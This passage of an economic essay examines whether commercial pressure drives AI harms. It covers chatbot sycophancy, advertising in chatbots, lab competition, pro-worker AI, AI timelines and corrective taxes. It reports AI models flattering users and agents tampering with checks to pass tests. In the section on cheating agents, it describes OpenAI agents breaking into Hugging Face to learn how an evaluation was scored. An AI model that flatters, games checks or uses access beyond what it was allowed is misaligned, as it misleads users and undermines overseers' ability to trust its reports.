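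Next, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. A company that measures success by return visits would therefore prefer the flattering version.

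Usage can't be the whole explanation, though. Seven of the 11 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so their developers may earn nothing from a longer conversation. Those developers still want people to adopt their models, and many train them on similar ratings.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found less reason to worry in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some people then consulted an ordinary chatbot, which raised 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected them to move apart. Apparently people learned something from the chatbot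 and allowed for its flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter people more, the benefit disappeared.

They also looked for signs that the market was making the problem worse. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but the average imbalance had not risen since 2024. People rated the extra-flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were perhaps slightly less willing to use it again.

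The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. People may dislike both scolding and fawning assistants. If companies have already settled near the amount of flattery users like best, the market gives them no reason to add more or to cut back. The studies also covered different subjects, and a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has less to teach its user than one discussing an investment.

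All 102 models showed flattery, but we can't tell from this whether training or the market is responsible, because the 17 companies use similar methods and also compete for the same users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI later explained that it had made several changes, each of which looked good separately. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

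That part was a training mistake, but the company had a chance to catch it. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The managers put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the model.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training methods to steer models away from flattery. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour, even if the model did well in user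 tests.

If OpenAI had cared only about usage, it would not have withdrawn a model that users seemed to like. But it also had a business reason to withdraw the update, whose flattery was flagrant enough to embarrass the company. Companies have less reason to remove milder flattery because it is less likely to cause a scandal. In its own account of what went wrong, OpenAI describes the decision to launch as an error of judgment and does not discuss commercial pressure.

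### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT carried no ads when OpenAI withdrew the update. The company announced plans for them on 16 January 2026, the day it launched Go, an $8-a-month subscription, in the United States, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. The ads started on 9 February.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which adults on the free and Go plans see ads and people on more expensive plans don't. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation and can also use past chats to choose them. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. It promised that ads would not influence answers, and during the test it kept them away from health, mental health and politics.

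OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The company announced on 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that they were available in 89 countries by 21 October. That revenue is still less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, and Meta earns $1 billion from ads in about a day and a half.

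Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Google has tested ads in its search engine's AI Mode, and Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that it is hiring an engineering director to bring them to its Gemini chatbot. The job involves using several messages in a conversation to work out what someone might buy. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has no ads.

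When subscribers pay a flat fee, longer conversations add to a chatbot company's computing costs but not to its revenue. With ads, an extra exchange can earn back its cost, which makes a chatbot more like a social media feed. OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence answers doesn't rule out training a model to prolong conversations, though there is no evidence that the company does so.

### What the models of advertising predict

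*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot company that decides, for each question, whether to show an ad. An ad earns money now but makes the user a little more likely to leave. Suppose an ad earns 2.4 cents on average and reduces the chance that the user comes back by 1 percentage point. If the user's future business is worth $2, the ad costs the company 2 cents in lost business and is worth showing. If it is worth $3, the ad costs 3 cents and is not worth showing.

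Rival chatbots make users more likely to leave, so competition reduces the number of ads. In simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but later had fewer users and subscribers, and removing the ads didn't fully reverse the decline. This suggests that a patient company facing real competition would limit its ads. A company that needs revenue soon might not, and users with years of saved conversations may find it harder to leave than the model assumes.

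*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) studies a company without rivals that sets the quality, ads and price of several plans. Better answers cost more to produce but also make ads more valuable, because a more capable model better identifies what someone needs. Ads can therefore pay for a useful service for people a subscription-only company would not serve.

Ads also make other users worse off, including some who never see them. Suppose an ad-free plan is worth $30 a month to someone, and a middle plan is worth $15 and costs $8. The middle plan would leave this person $7 better off, so they will switch to it if the ad-free plan costs more than $23. If ads cut the middle plan's value to $12 and its price stays the same, it would leave them only $4 better off, and the company can charge $26 for the same ad-free plan.

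Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on ads is sometimes better for users than either a ban or no limit, because it preserves some of the money that pays for the free service. Cheaper computing also reduces the number of ads many people see, although total ad revenue can still rise.

Neither model includes flattery. Both treat ads as a nuisance that makes the service less useful, and leave out the possibility that a company would train its chatbot to be more agreeable in order to show more ads. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect either, though it matters most for comparing chatbots with social media.

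### Agents that cheat

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, for example by writing and running code. Developers often train them on tasks that a program can check. If the score goes up whenever the checks pass, an agent can raise it by doing the work or by tampering with the checks. This happens because the score measures something slightly different from what the developer wants, not because raters like flattery.

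In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan reported how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent.

Cheating rates thus varied widely between companies that compete for the same customers and investors, and between models from a single company. If market pressure were enough to make agents cheat often, the rates should be closer together. The differences suggest that the rates depend on technical and managerial choices, such as how carefully a developer designs its checks and how much cheating its managers will accept at release.

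The comparison has limits. The two Google models differ in capability and purpose, since Google has used the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. A company might also spend less on fixing the faults of a cheap model, in which case the market would explain part of the difference. The 25 scenarios also can't represent everything customers do with agents.

Customers also have more reason to object to cheating than to flattery. A business loses money when an agent only pretends to have fixed its software, so it has good reason to complain or switch to a rival, while people mostly enjoy a chatbot's flattery. We should therefore expect commercial pressure to reduce the cheating that customers notice, but to do less about cheating that they can't detect or that harms somebody else.

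According to an August investigation by the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This is the most serious known case, and it did not involve customers.

### Competition between laboratories

Developers can usually make models safer by testing them for longer or training them more slowly, but both delay release. A company that expects its rivals to keep going may decide that it can't risk the delay. In that case, the training method causes the fault, and competition explains why the company releases the model before fixing it.

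Some former employees of the leading companies have said this is happening. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Former employees know things outsiders don't, but those who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried, and colleagues who stayed may disagree.

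OpenAI slowed down twice that late summer and autumn. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut off live internet access during this training, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Stopping its most important work for 11 days is expensive for a company in a close race, so competition doesn't make caution impossible.

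But both pauses were short, and the September one followed a failure of control. They show that OpenAI will stop when something has visibly gone wrong. The people who resigned worried about whether companies take enough care beforehand, and a pause after an incident is weak evidence of that. A company may also pause for commercial reasons, because another incident could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

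Resignations can also make AI companies less cautious. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they do, the companies lose skills and some credibility, but the people who remain may be less inclined to argue for a pause.

### What a public laboratory would inherit

A public laboratory, such as the Swiss group that built Apertus, could avoid advertising altogether. It would then have to fund its free service some other way, or offer free users less.

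A laboratory not run for profit would not automatically avoid flattery. If it trained its model on the same comparisons that companies use, its reward model would learn the same bias. It would be freer to choose raters who value correction and to accept a less popular chatbot. But if it had to justify its budget by its number of users, it would also be reluctant to annoy them, and its managers could make the same mistake as OpenAI's if they relied on user tests.

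Cheating by agents would be even harder to avoid, because a flawed check rewards cheating in any laboratory. A public laboratory could publish its checks so that outsiders could look for flaws, although the published checks might end up in the training data of later models. Its freedom to delay a release would depend on why the government funded it. A laboratory meant to serve schools and hospitals could wait for more tests, but one set up to keep pace with a foreign rival would be in much the same race as OpenAI and Anthropic.

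## Does the market favour AI that replaces workers?

People complain about AI that works well, as well as about faulty products such as chatbots that flatter and agents that cheat, because companies may use AI that works well to replace their employees. Hinton blames capitalism for this outcome. The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) trace the problem to what developers choose to build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, written for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, they apply the theory of directed technical change to AI. They argue that markets put too much money into AI that does people's jobs and too little into AI that makes people better at their jobs.

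### Five types of technology

In their account, expertise earns high pay only if employers need it and few people have it. American school crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both keep people safe, but almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

The economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types and take most of their examples from electricians' work.

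| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour-augmenting** | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| **Capital-augmenting** | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| **Automating** | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| **Expertise-levelling** | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, down for the experts | Up or down |
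| **Task-creating** | Fibre-optic networks need installers who understand them | Up | Up |

A better tool can leave workers worse off by lowering the price of what they make. If electricians can wire twice as many offices in a day, but competition cuts the price per office by 60 per cent, each electrician's takings fall by a fifth. A levelling tool that lets a technician do a laboratory's work helps the technician but takes work from the laboratory. Automation lowers prices for customers but makes the installer's skill unnecessary.

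New tasks avoid these losses because nobody was doing them before. Autor's earlier research estimated that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is the main reason why two centuries of automation haven't driven labour's share of income towards zero. But the new work doesn't always go to the people whose work was automated. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and office jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education.

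Technology that only creates new tasks produces only winners, but the economists acknowledge that most real technologies combine this type with others. Cars, for example, created work for mechanics and took it from grooms.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

They illustrate the difference with hypothetical AI products for the 161,000 Americans who maintain aircraft, whose median pay in 2024 was $79,000. One product, the Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would save money and have no reason to keep paying for mechanics' expertise. Even if they hired more people, mechanics' pay would fall.

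The Assistant works with a trained mechanic. It analyses photographs and test data, suggests what to check next, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics could take on rare faults that were previously too difficult for them. But it would also let novices do work that only experienced mechanics could do before, so it is partly a levelling technology.

Only the third product, Liftoff, fully passes the test. It trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no established workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues admit this makes it an unusual case.

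Employers also influence which type a tool becomes. A product called Empowerment Companion coaches cleaners, including people with disabilities, through their tasks and uses computer vision to check the results. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same and that the difference lies in what the designers intended. They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

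### Why companies might automate too much

A profit-seeking company should buy whichever tool raises productivity most, so there must be a reason if it neglects a better one. It is also uncertain whether companies do neglect better tools. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. In the Brookings abstract, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

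The market may fail when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a union bargained for it or because a profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a worker produces $100 of goods an hour and earns $50, but could earn only $30 elsewhere. A machine could produce the same goods for $40 an hour.

| Dollars per hour | Keep the worker | Use the machine |
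|---|---|---|
| **Value of the goods** | 100 | 100 |
| **Wage or machine cost** | 50 | 40 |
| **Owners' profit** | 50 | 60 |
| **Worker's pay, here or elsewhere** | 50 | 30 |
| **Profit and pay together** | 100 | 90 |

Suppose a company pays a worker $50 an hour, the worker could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine could do the job for $40. If the company automates, its owners gain $10 an hour and the worker loses $20, so the economy as a whole is $10 worse off. The worker costs the company $50, but $20 of that is a transfer from the owners to the worker. The real cost of keeping the worker is the $30 of output they would produce elsewhere. So the company automates whenever the machine costs less than $50 an hour, although total output rises only if it costs less than $30.

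A worker who knew all this could offer to stay for $39, and both sides would be better off than if the machine replaced the worker. Some unions and employers make such bargains. But workers may not believe the threat of replacement, and a company that cuts pay may lose its best people. The waste arises only where wages are hard to renegotiate.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents and that workers' earnings suffer. That research covers earlier machines and software, so it shows that the motive exists but not how strongly it affects AI. Managers may also automate to weaken a union, much as Noble thought managers chose numerical control to weaken machinists. A publicly owned employer with a tight budget would face a similar temptation, since it also counts the whole wage as a cost.

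Surveillance software can reduce workers' rents without replacing anyone. Managers who can watch workers constantly have less need to motivate them with good pay. In Colombia, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to analyse video from employees' homes and send managers screenshots of infractions such as eating at a desk.

Taxes may also favour AI that replaces workers. A 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated the effective American tax rate on labour at roughly 25 to 33 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose that taxes add 30 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of software. If an employee costs $40 an hour before tax and equivalent software costs $45, the employer pays $52 for the employee and $47.25 for the software. The employer therefore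 buys the software, even though it uses $5 more of the economy's resources every hour.

Software that helps an employee qualifies for the same low rate, but the tax code still penalises collaborative AI indirectly, because the labour of the employee who uses it is taxed more heavily. Legislators created this bias and could remove it without changing private ownership, so it is a poor argument against capitalism in general.

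Developers have their own incentives to favour automation. The leading AI companies know how to sell it to businesses, and many start-ups build on those companies' models or hope to be bought by them. A collaborative tool may also need years of development when an automated one is ready to sell. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the market might eventually correct this if worker-friendly tools are profitable, so their claim depends on strong path dependence, which nobody has measured for AI. The rapid spread of AI scribes among doctors suggests that vendors will build tools for skilled workers when somebody pays for them.

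### An ideal is not a price

The last cause on their list is the ambition of AI researchers. From its beginnings, the field has aimed to build machines that outthink people at every mental task, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Acemoglu and colleagues call this ambition an ideology and say it steers researchers, companies and funding agencies towards replacing people.

This may well be true, but it weakens a purely economic account. Taxes and subsidies change how profitable a project is, which may not matter to someone who wants to build AGI for its own sake. Researchers had that ambition long before they could make money from it, and scientists at public laboratories can have it too. The economists say they have little advice on how to change the ideology of a scientific field.

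Profit and ideology are hard to separate here. Many investors don't share the researchers' ideals, but a machine that could do most paid work might earn its owner a large part of what employers now spend on wages. That would give investors a reason to pursue AGI even if the researchers gave up on it, and the researchers would have far less money to pursue it without investors.

### Does “pro-worker” make sense as a goal?

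Within weeks, the economist Joshua Gans published an irritated reply arguing that the definition contradicts itself. A pro-worker tool is supposed to both spread capabilities and make expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Literate people did well when few others could read and write. Universal schooling ended their advantage, and nobody calls it anti-worker. Under the paper's classification, teaching, which is Gans's own profession, is an expertise-levelling technology with mixed effects on workers.

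This is a good objection to the label, but a weaker one to the analysis. The economists say that levelling has winners and losers, as mass literacy did. They acknowledge that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker, and one of their proposals, to loosen licensing rules so that nurses could do more of what doctors do, would encourage levelling. Gans does show that governments would be wrong to promote only the technologies that pass the strict test, because a tool that helped a million novices and cut the pay of a thousand experts would fail it.

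Gans also objects that the nine proposed policies don't follow from any identified market failure. Economists saw fossil fuels as a problem because polluters didn't pay for pollution, and he asks what the market fails to price here. He overstates the point, since equal taxes on labour and software would address a specific distortion, and antitrust enforcement would address the power of incumbents. But more AI expertise in government would be useful with or without a theory of automation. No proposal deals directly with rents, the one failure in which profit itself leads a company to reduce total output.

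*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the broader objection that nobody can predict what a technology will do to jobs. It gives the example of cash machines, which were expected to eliminate bank tellers. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped to launch ride-hailing. An official who tried to protect jobs when these tools appeared could have blocked the jobs that came later.

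Ride-hailing is less reassuring than AEI suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. The technology created work but made knowledge of the streets nearly worthless. That loss was fairly predictable, although the number of new drivers was not. AEI itself ends by forecasting that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will eventually follow.

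The difficulty of predicting AI's effects is a stronger argument against governments choosing technologies than against their removing distortions. A government can stop taxing mechanics' labour more heavily than software without knowing what AI will do to mechanics.

### How distant is AI that replaces experts?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect collaboration to outlast automation because a tool that replaces an expert must be right nearly all the time, whereas one that assists an expert can be useful despite many faults, since the expert will catch them. In February 2026 they called AGI a distant goal and said that AI wasn't ready to automate most expert work. In July, Acemoglu (2026) again urged developers to turn towards pro-worker AI in an article for *The Atlantic*, *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*.

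Newer evidence counts against the word "distant". METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, which would make it eight times as long in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and found some abilities still improving exponentially. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

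When a program can check an AI's answer, a failure does little harm because the company can run the model again. So although succeeding only half the time seems to support the argument about reliability, an AI that needs two attempts to write working software can still replace a programmer.

The exact length of the time horizons is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the scale is also uneven, because tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to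 5 hours.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

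Work inside companies is also harder for AI models than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time with data from two AI companies' own staff. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figures may understate what the models can do, because real assignments are often vague and some may be impossible for anyone. But employers have to deal with vague assignments too, so the company data are more relevant to jobs than the benchmarks.

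The most alarming forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

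Their main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate that matters most to the forecast.

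Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have erred in both directions, so their record gives no simple correction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their newer model then underestimated progress, giving a less than 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they now infer at Anthropic.

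AI may still take years to replace most experts, especially where judgment is hard to check. But it is no longer safe to assume that programmers, researchers and others who work mainly at a computer will have a long period of collaboration with AI.

### If collaboration is only a phase

Companies that neglect pro-worker AI might reasonably expect full automation to make it obsolete soon. Suppose a collaborative tool costs $10 million to develop and earns $3 million a year. If full automation makes it obsolete in two years, it earns only $6 million and isn't worth building. In that case, the low investment in such tools wouldn't be a market failure.

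Part of the argument still holds if no one knows how long the tool will last. If it is equally likely to last two years or ten, it earns $18 million on average. Even a one-in-six chance of lasting ten years is enough to break even on average, ignoring interest. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point when they argue that society should prepare for many possible futures, several of which don't include AGI. The risk is greater for a person deciding whether to spend years training as a translator, who can't spread it over many projects as a company can.

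The AI Futures forecast is about white-collar jobs, but AI could also threaten manual workers, such as the electricians, cleaners and delivery workers who make up most of the paper's examples. Even if robots were too clumsy to replace mechanics, an airline could give the Assistant's advice to an untrained person once it was reliable enough, and the Assistant would become the Automator. The airline would still need someone to do the physical work, but it would no longer need the expertise that earned mechanics $79,000 a year.

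Path dependence is a less important market failure in a short transition if the technologies that a bias favours would soon arrive anyway. The tax bias still affects how early a company replaces a worker, and a few years' delay could be worth a great deal to someone nearing retirement.

After the transition, the direction of innovation would matter much less to workers' pay. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages eventually recovered, largely because railways, new industries and offices created tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, new tasks will no longer restore the demand for workers. Most households would then depend more on their assets and government payments than on their work.

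## Can taxes, lawsuits and subsidies steer technology elsewhere?

Governments already influence what companies invent, often without intending to. The United States, for example, taxes labour more heavily than software, which encourages companies to automate. Governments can also steer invention on purpose, by making harmful projects less profitable and useful ones more profitable. The discussion of expected profits described an imaginary project of each kind. Project A would earn its developer 5 and cost everyone else 8, while Project B would lose its developer 2 and give everyone else 12.

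### Charges and subsidies

A charge of 8 turns A's profit of 5 into a loss of 3, which equals the project's net loss to society. The company then drops A without a ban. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou. Any subsidy above 2 makes B worth building for the company, and a subsidy of 3 leaves it with a profit of 1. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the company, so society still gains 10, minus what it costs to collect the taxes.

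A charge of 6 would also stop A, but the charge should match the full harm because the company might be able to make the project safer. If spending another 1 on the design would cut the harm from 8 to 2, a company charged for the actual harm will spend the 1, pay a charge of 2 and keep a profit of 2. A flat fee of 8 on every project of this type would stop the safer version too.

Britain's levy on sugary soft drinks gave profit-seeking companies a reason to sell drinks with less sugar. From April 2018, manufacturers paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams. The government had announced the levy two years earlier, and many companies changed their recipes before it took effect. Peter Scarborough of the University of Oxford and his colleagues found that the share of drinks above the lower threshold fell from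 about half in 2015 to 15 per cent in early 2019.

Few harms of technology are as easy to measure as sugar. If officials estimate A's harm at 4 when it is 8, the company pays the charge, builds A and still earns 1. Subsidies waste money when officials can't tell which projects need them. If ten companies receive the subsidy of 3 and eight would have gone ahead anyway, the government pays 30 to get two extra projects.

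### Taxing online advertising

Compulsive scrolling is harder to measure than sugar, but advertising revenue is easy to count. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, platforms aim ads at people who trust them too much, and users are better off with a subscription than with heavy advertising. A tax on ad revenue can therefore help users by making subscriptions more profitable than ads. Suppose the hypothetical service with 100 million users, which earns $5 million a day from ads, could earn $4.7 million from subscriptions instead. A 10 per cent tax on ad revenue would leave it with $4.5 million from ads, so it would switch.

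A flat tax may also change nothing. If subscriptions would bring in only $3 million, the company keeps the ads and pays the tax. Because the government takes a tenth of revenue however the company earns it, the most profitable number of ads stays the same, unless extra ads cost the company something. The company also has the same reasons to rank angry posts highly.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a mix of taxes and subsidies with varying rates would do better than one with flat rates. It would still fall short of the ideal, because users choose their own plans and officials can't tell naive users from sophisticated ones. It also wouldn't eliminate advertising, because ads in this model tell people something true about products as well as deceiving them.

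Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. According to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026), companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue paid 2.5 per cent on ads shown in the state, and the rate rose to 10 per cent for companies with $15 billion or more. The state hoped to raise about $250 million a year for schools. It was only loosely a corrective tax, because the rate depended on a company's revenue, regardless of whether its ads were honest or misleading.

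In 2025 a federal appeals court found that part of Maryland's digital ad tax law violated the right to free speech because it stopped companies from telling customers about the tax. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, a state administrative body, struck down the whole tax and ordered refunds for Apple, Google and Peacock TV. The state appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

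The tax court objected to the use of worldwide revenue to set the rate, which legislators could fix. Its other main objection is harder to get around. A 1998 federal law forbids states from taxing online services unless they also tax similar services offline, and the court saw little difference between digital ads and print or billboard ads. The economic argument for the tax depends on digital ads being different. Unlike billboard owners, online platforms can show an ad to the people most likely to believe it, and they earn more by keeping users online longer. A state could avoid the problem by taxing all advertising, but then newspapers would also pay a tax meant to address the harms of social media.

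Advertisers may also end up paying the tax. After Britain and Austria taxed the revenue of large online companies, Google added a surcharge to the bills of people advertising there, 2 per cent in Britain and 5 per cent in Austria. A surcharge discourages people from buying online ads, which helps if the aim is fewer ads, but it does little to change the platform's own choices.

### Why a carbon tax needs a partner

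Carmakers responded to fuel prices, but they also kept building on the engines they already knew. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous studied these two forces together in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, companies make goods with a clean input or a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve. The market fails because companies don't pay for pollution and scientists ignore how their work helps later researchers in the same field. The economists conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax for the pollution with a research subsidy for the neglected clean field.

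A carbon tax alone could both cut pollution and redirect research, but it would have to be very high. Suppose a driver values a trip at $10 more than the fuel costs, and the pollution does $4 of damage. With a $4 tax, the driver still takes the trip, which is the right outcome because the trip is worth more than the damage. If researchers would abandon petrol engines only at a tax of $12, the driver would not take the trip, and society would lose its net benefit of $6.

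The earlier example of path dependence roughly shows how a carbon tax and a research subsidy can work together. In that example, petrol engines had a 16-fold technological lead, which made research on them twice as profitable as research on clean engines. Suppose a carbon tax equal to the damage from emissions cuts that ratio from 2 to 1.6. Researchers would still choose petrol. But if the government also pays 40 per cent of the cost of clean research, clean research becomes slightly more profitable and clean technology starts to catch up. Once petrol's lead has shrunk to about 2.4-fold, the tax alone is enough to keep researchers working on clean engines, and the government can end the subsidy.

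In the 2012 model too, a temporary policy is enough when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, but governments have to keep intervening when the inputs are poor substitutes. In either case, waiting makes the later switch to clean technology take longer, because dirty technology improves in the meantime.

The United States has mostly tried subsidies without a carbon tax. In 2022 Congress created large tax credits for clean power and electric cars, and in 2025 a new majority ended the credit for buying a new electric car and cut back many of the others. The credits mainly rewarded production and purchases, which encourages research by enlarging the market. But a carmaker needs years to develop a model, and it can't count on a market that may shrink after an election. A new government can repeal a tax too, but it then has to make up the lost revenue.

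### Suing Meta

A lawsuit can act like a corrective charge without officials having to estimate the harm in advance. If everyone harmed by project A could sue and recover their losses, the company would expect to pay 8 and wouldn't build it. If only a quarter of them sued and won, it would expect to pay 2, keep a profit of 3 and go ahead. Courts can also force a company to hand over internal documents, so a case may reveal harms that outsiders could only suspect.

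American courts first held social media companies liable on a large scale in 2026. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) notes that the state had asked for $2 billion, and that a judge would decide in a second phase whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay for programmes to deal with it. Within 48 hours a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features and awarded $6 million over one young woman's use of their apps.

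In May, shortly before trial, Meta settled one of the other pending cases, a Kentucky school district's lawsuit over the cost of students' mental health problems (Ortutay, *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*, 2026). In July it appealed the Los Angeles verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

On 18 August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing features that addicted children and hiding the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit before safety and designed its products to increase how often and how long people used them. He added that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down, which is roughly true of platforms funded by advertising. Meta's lawyers had warned that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion,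 though legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible.

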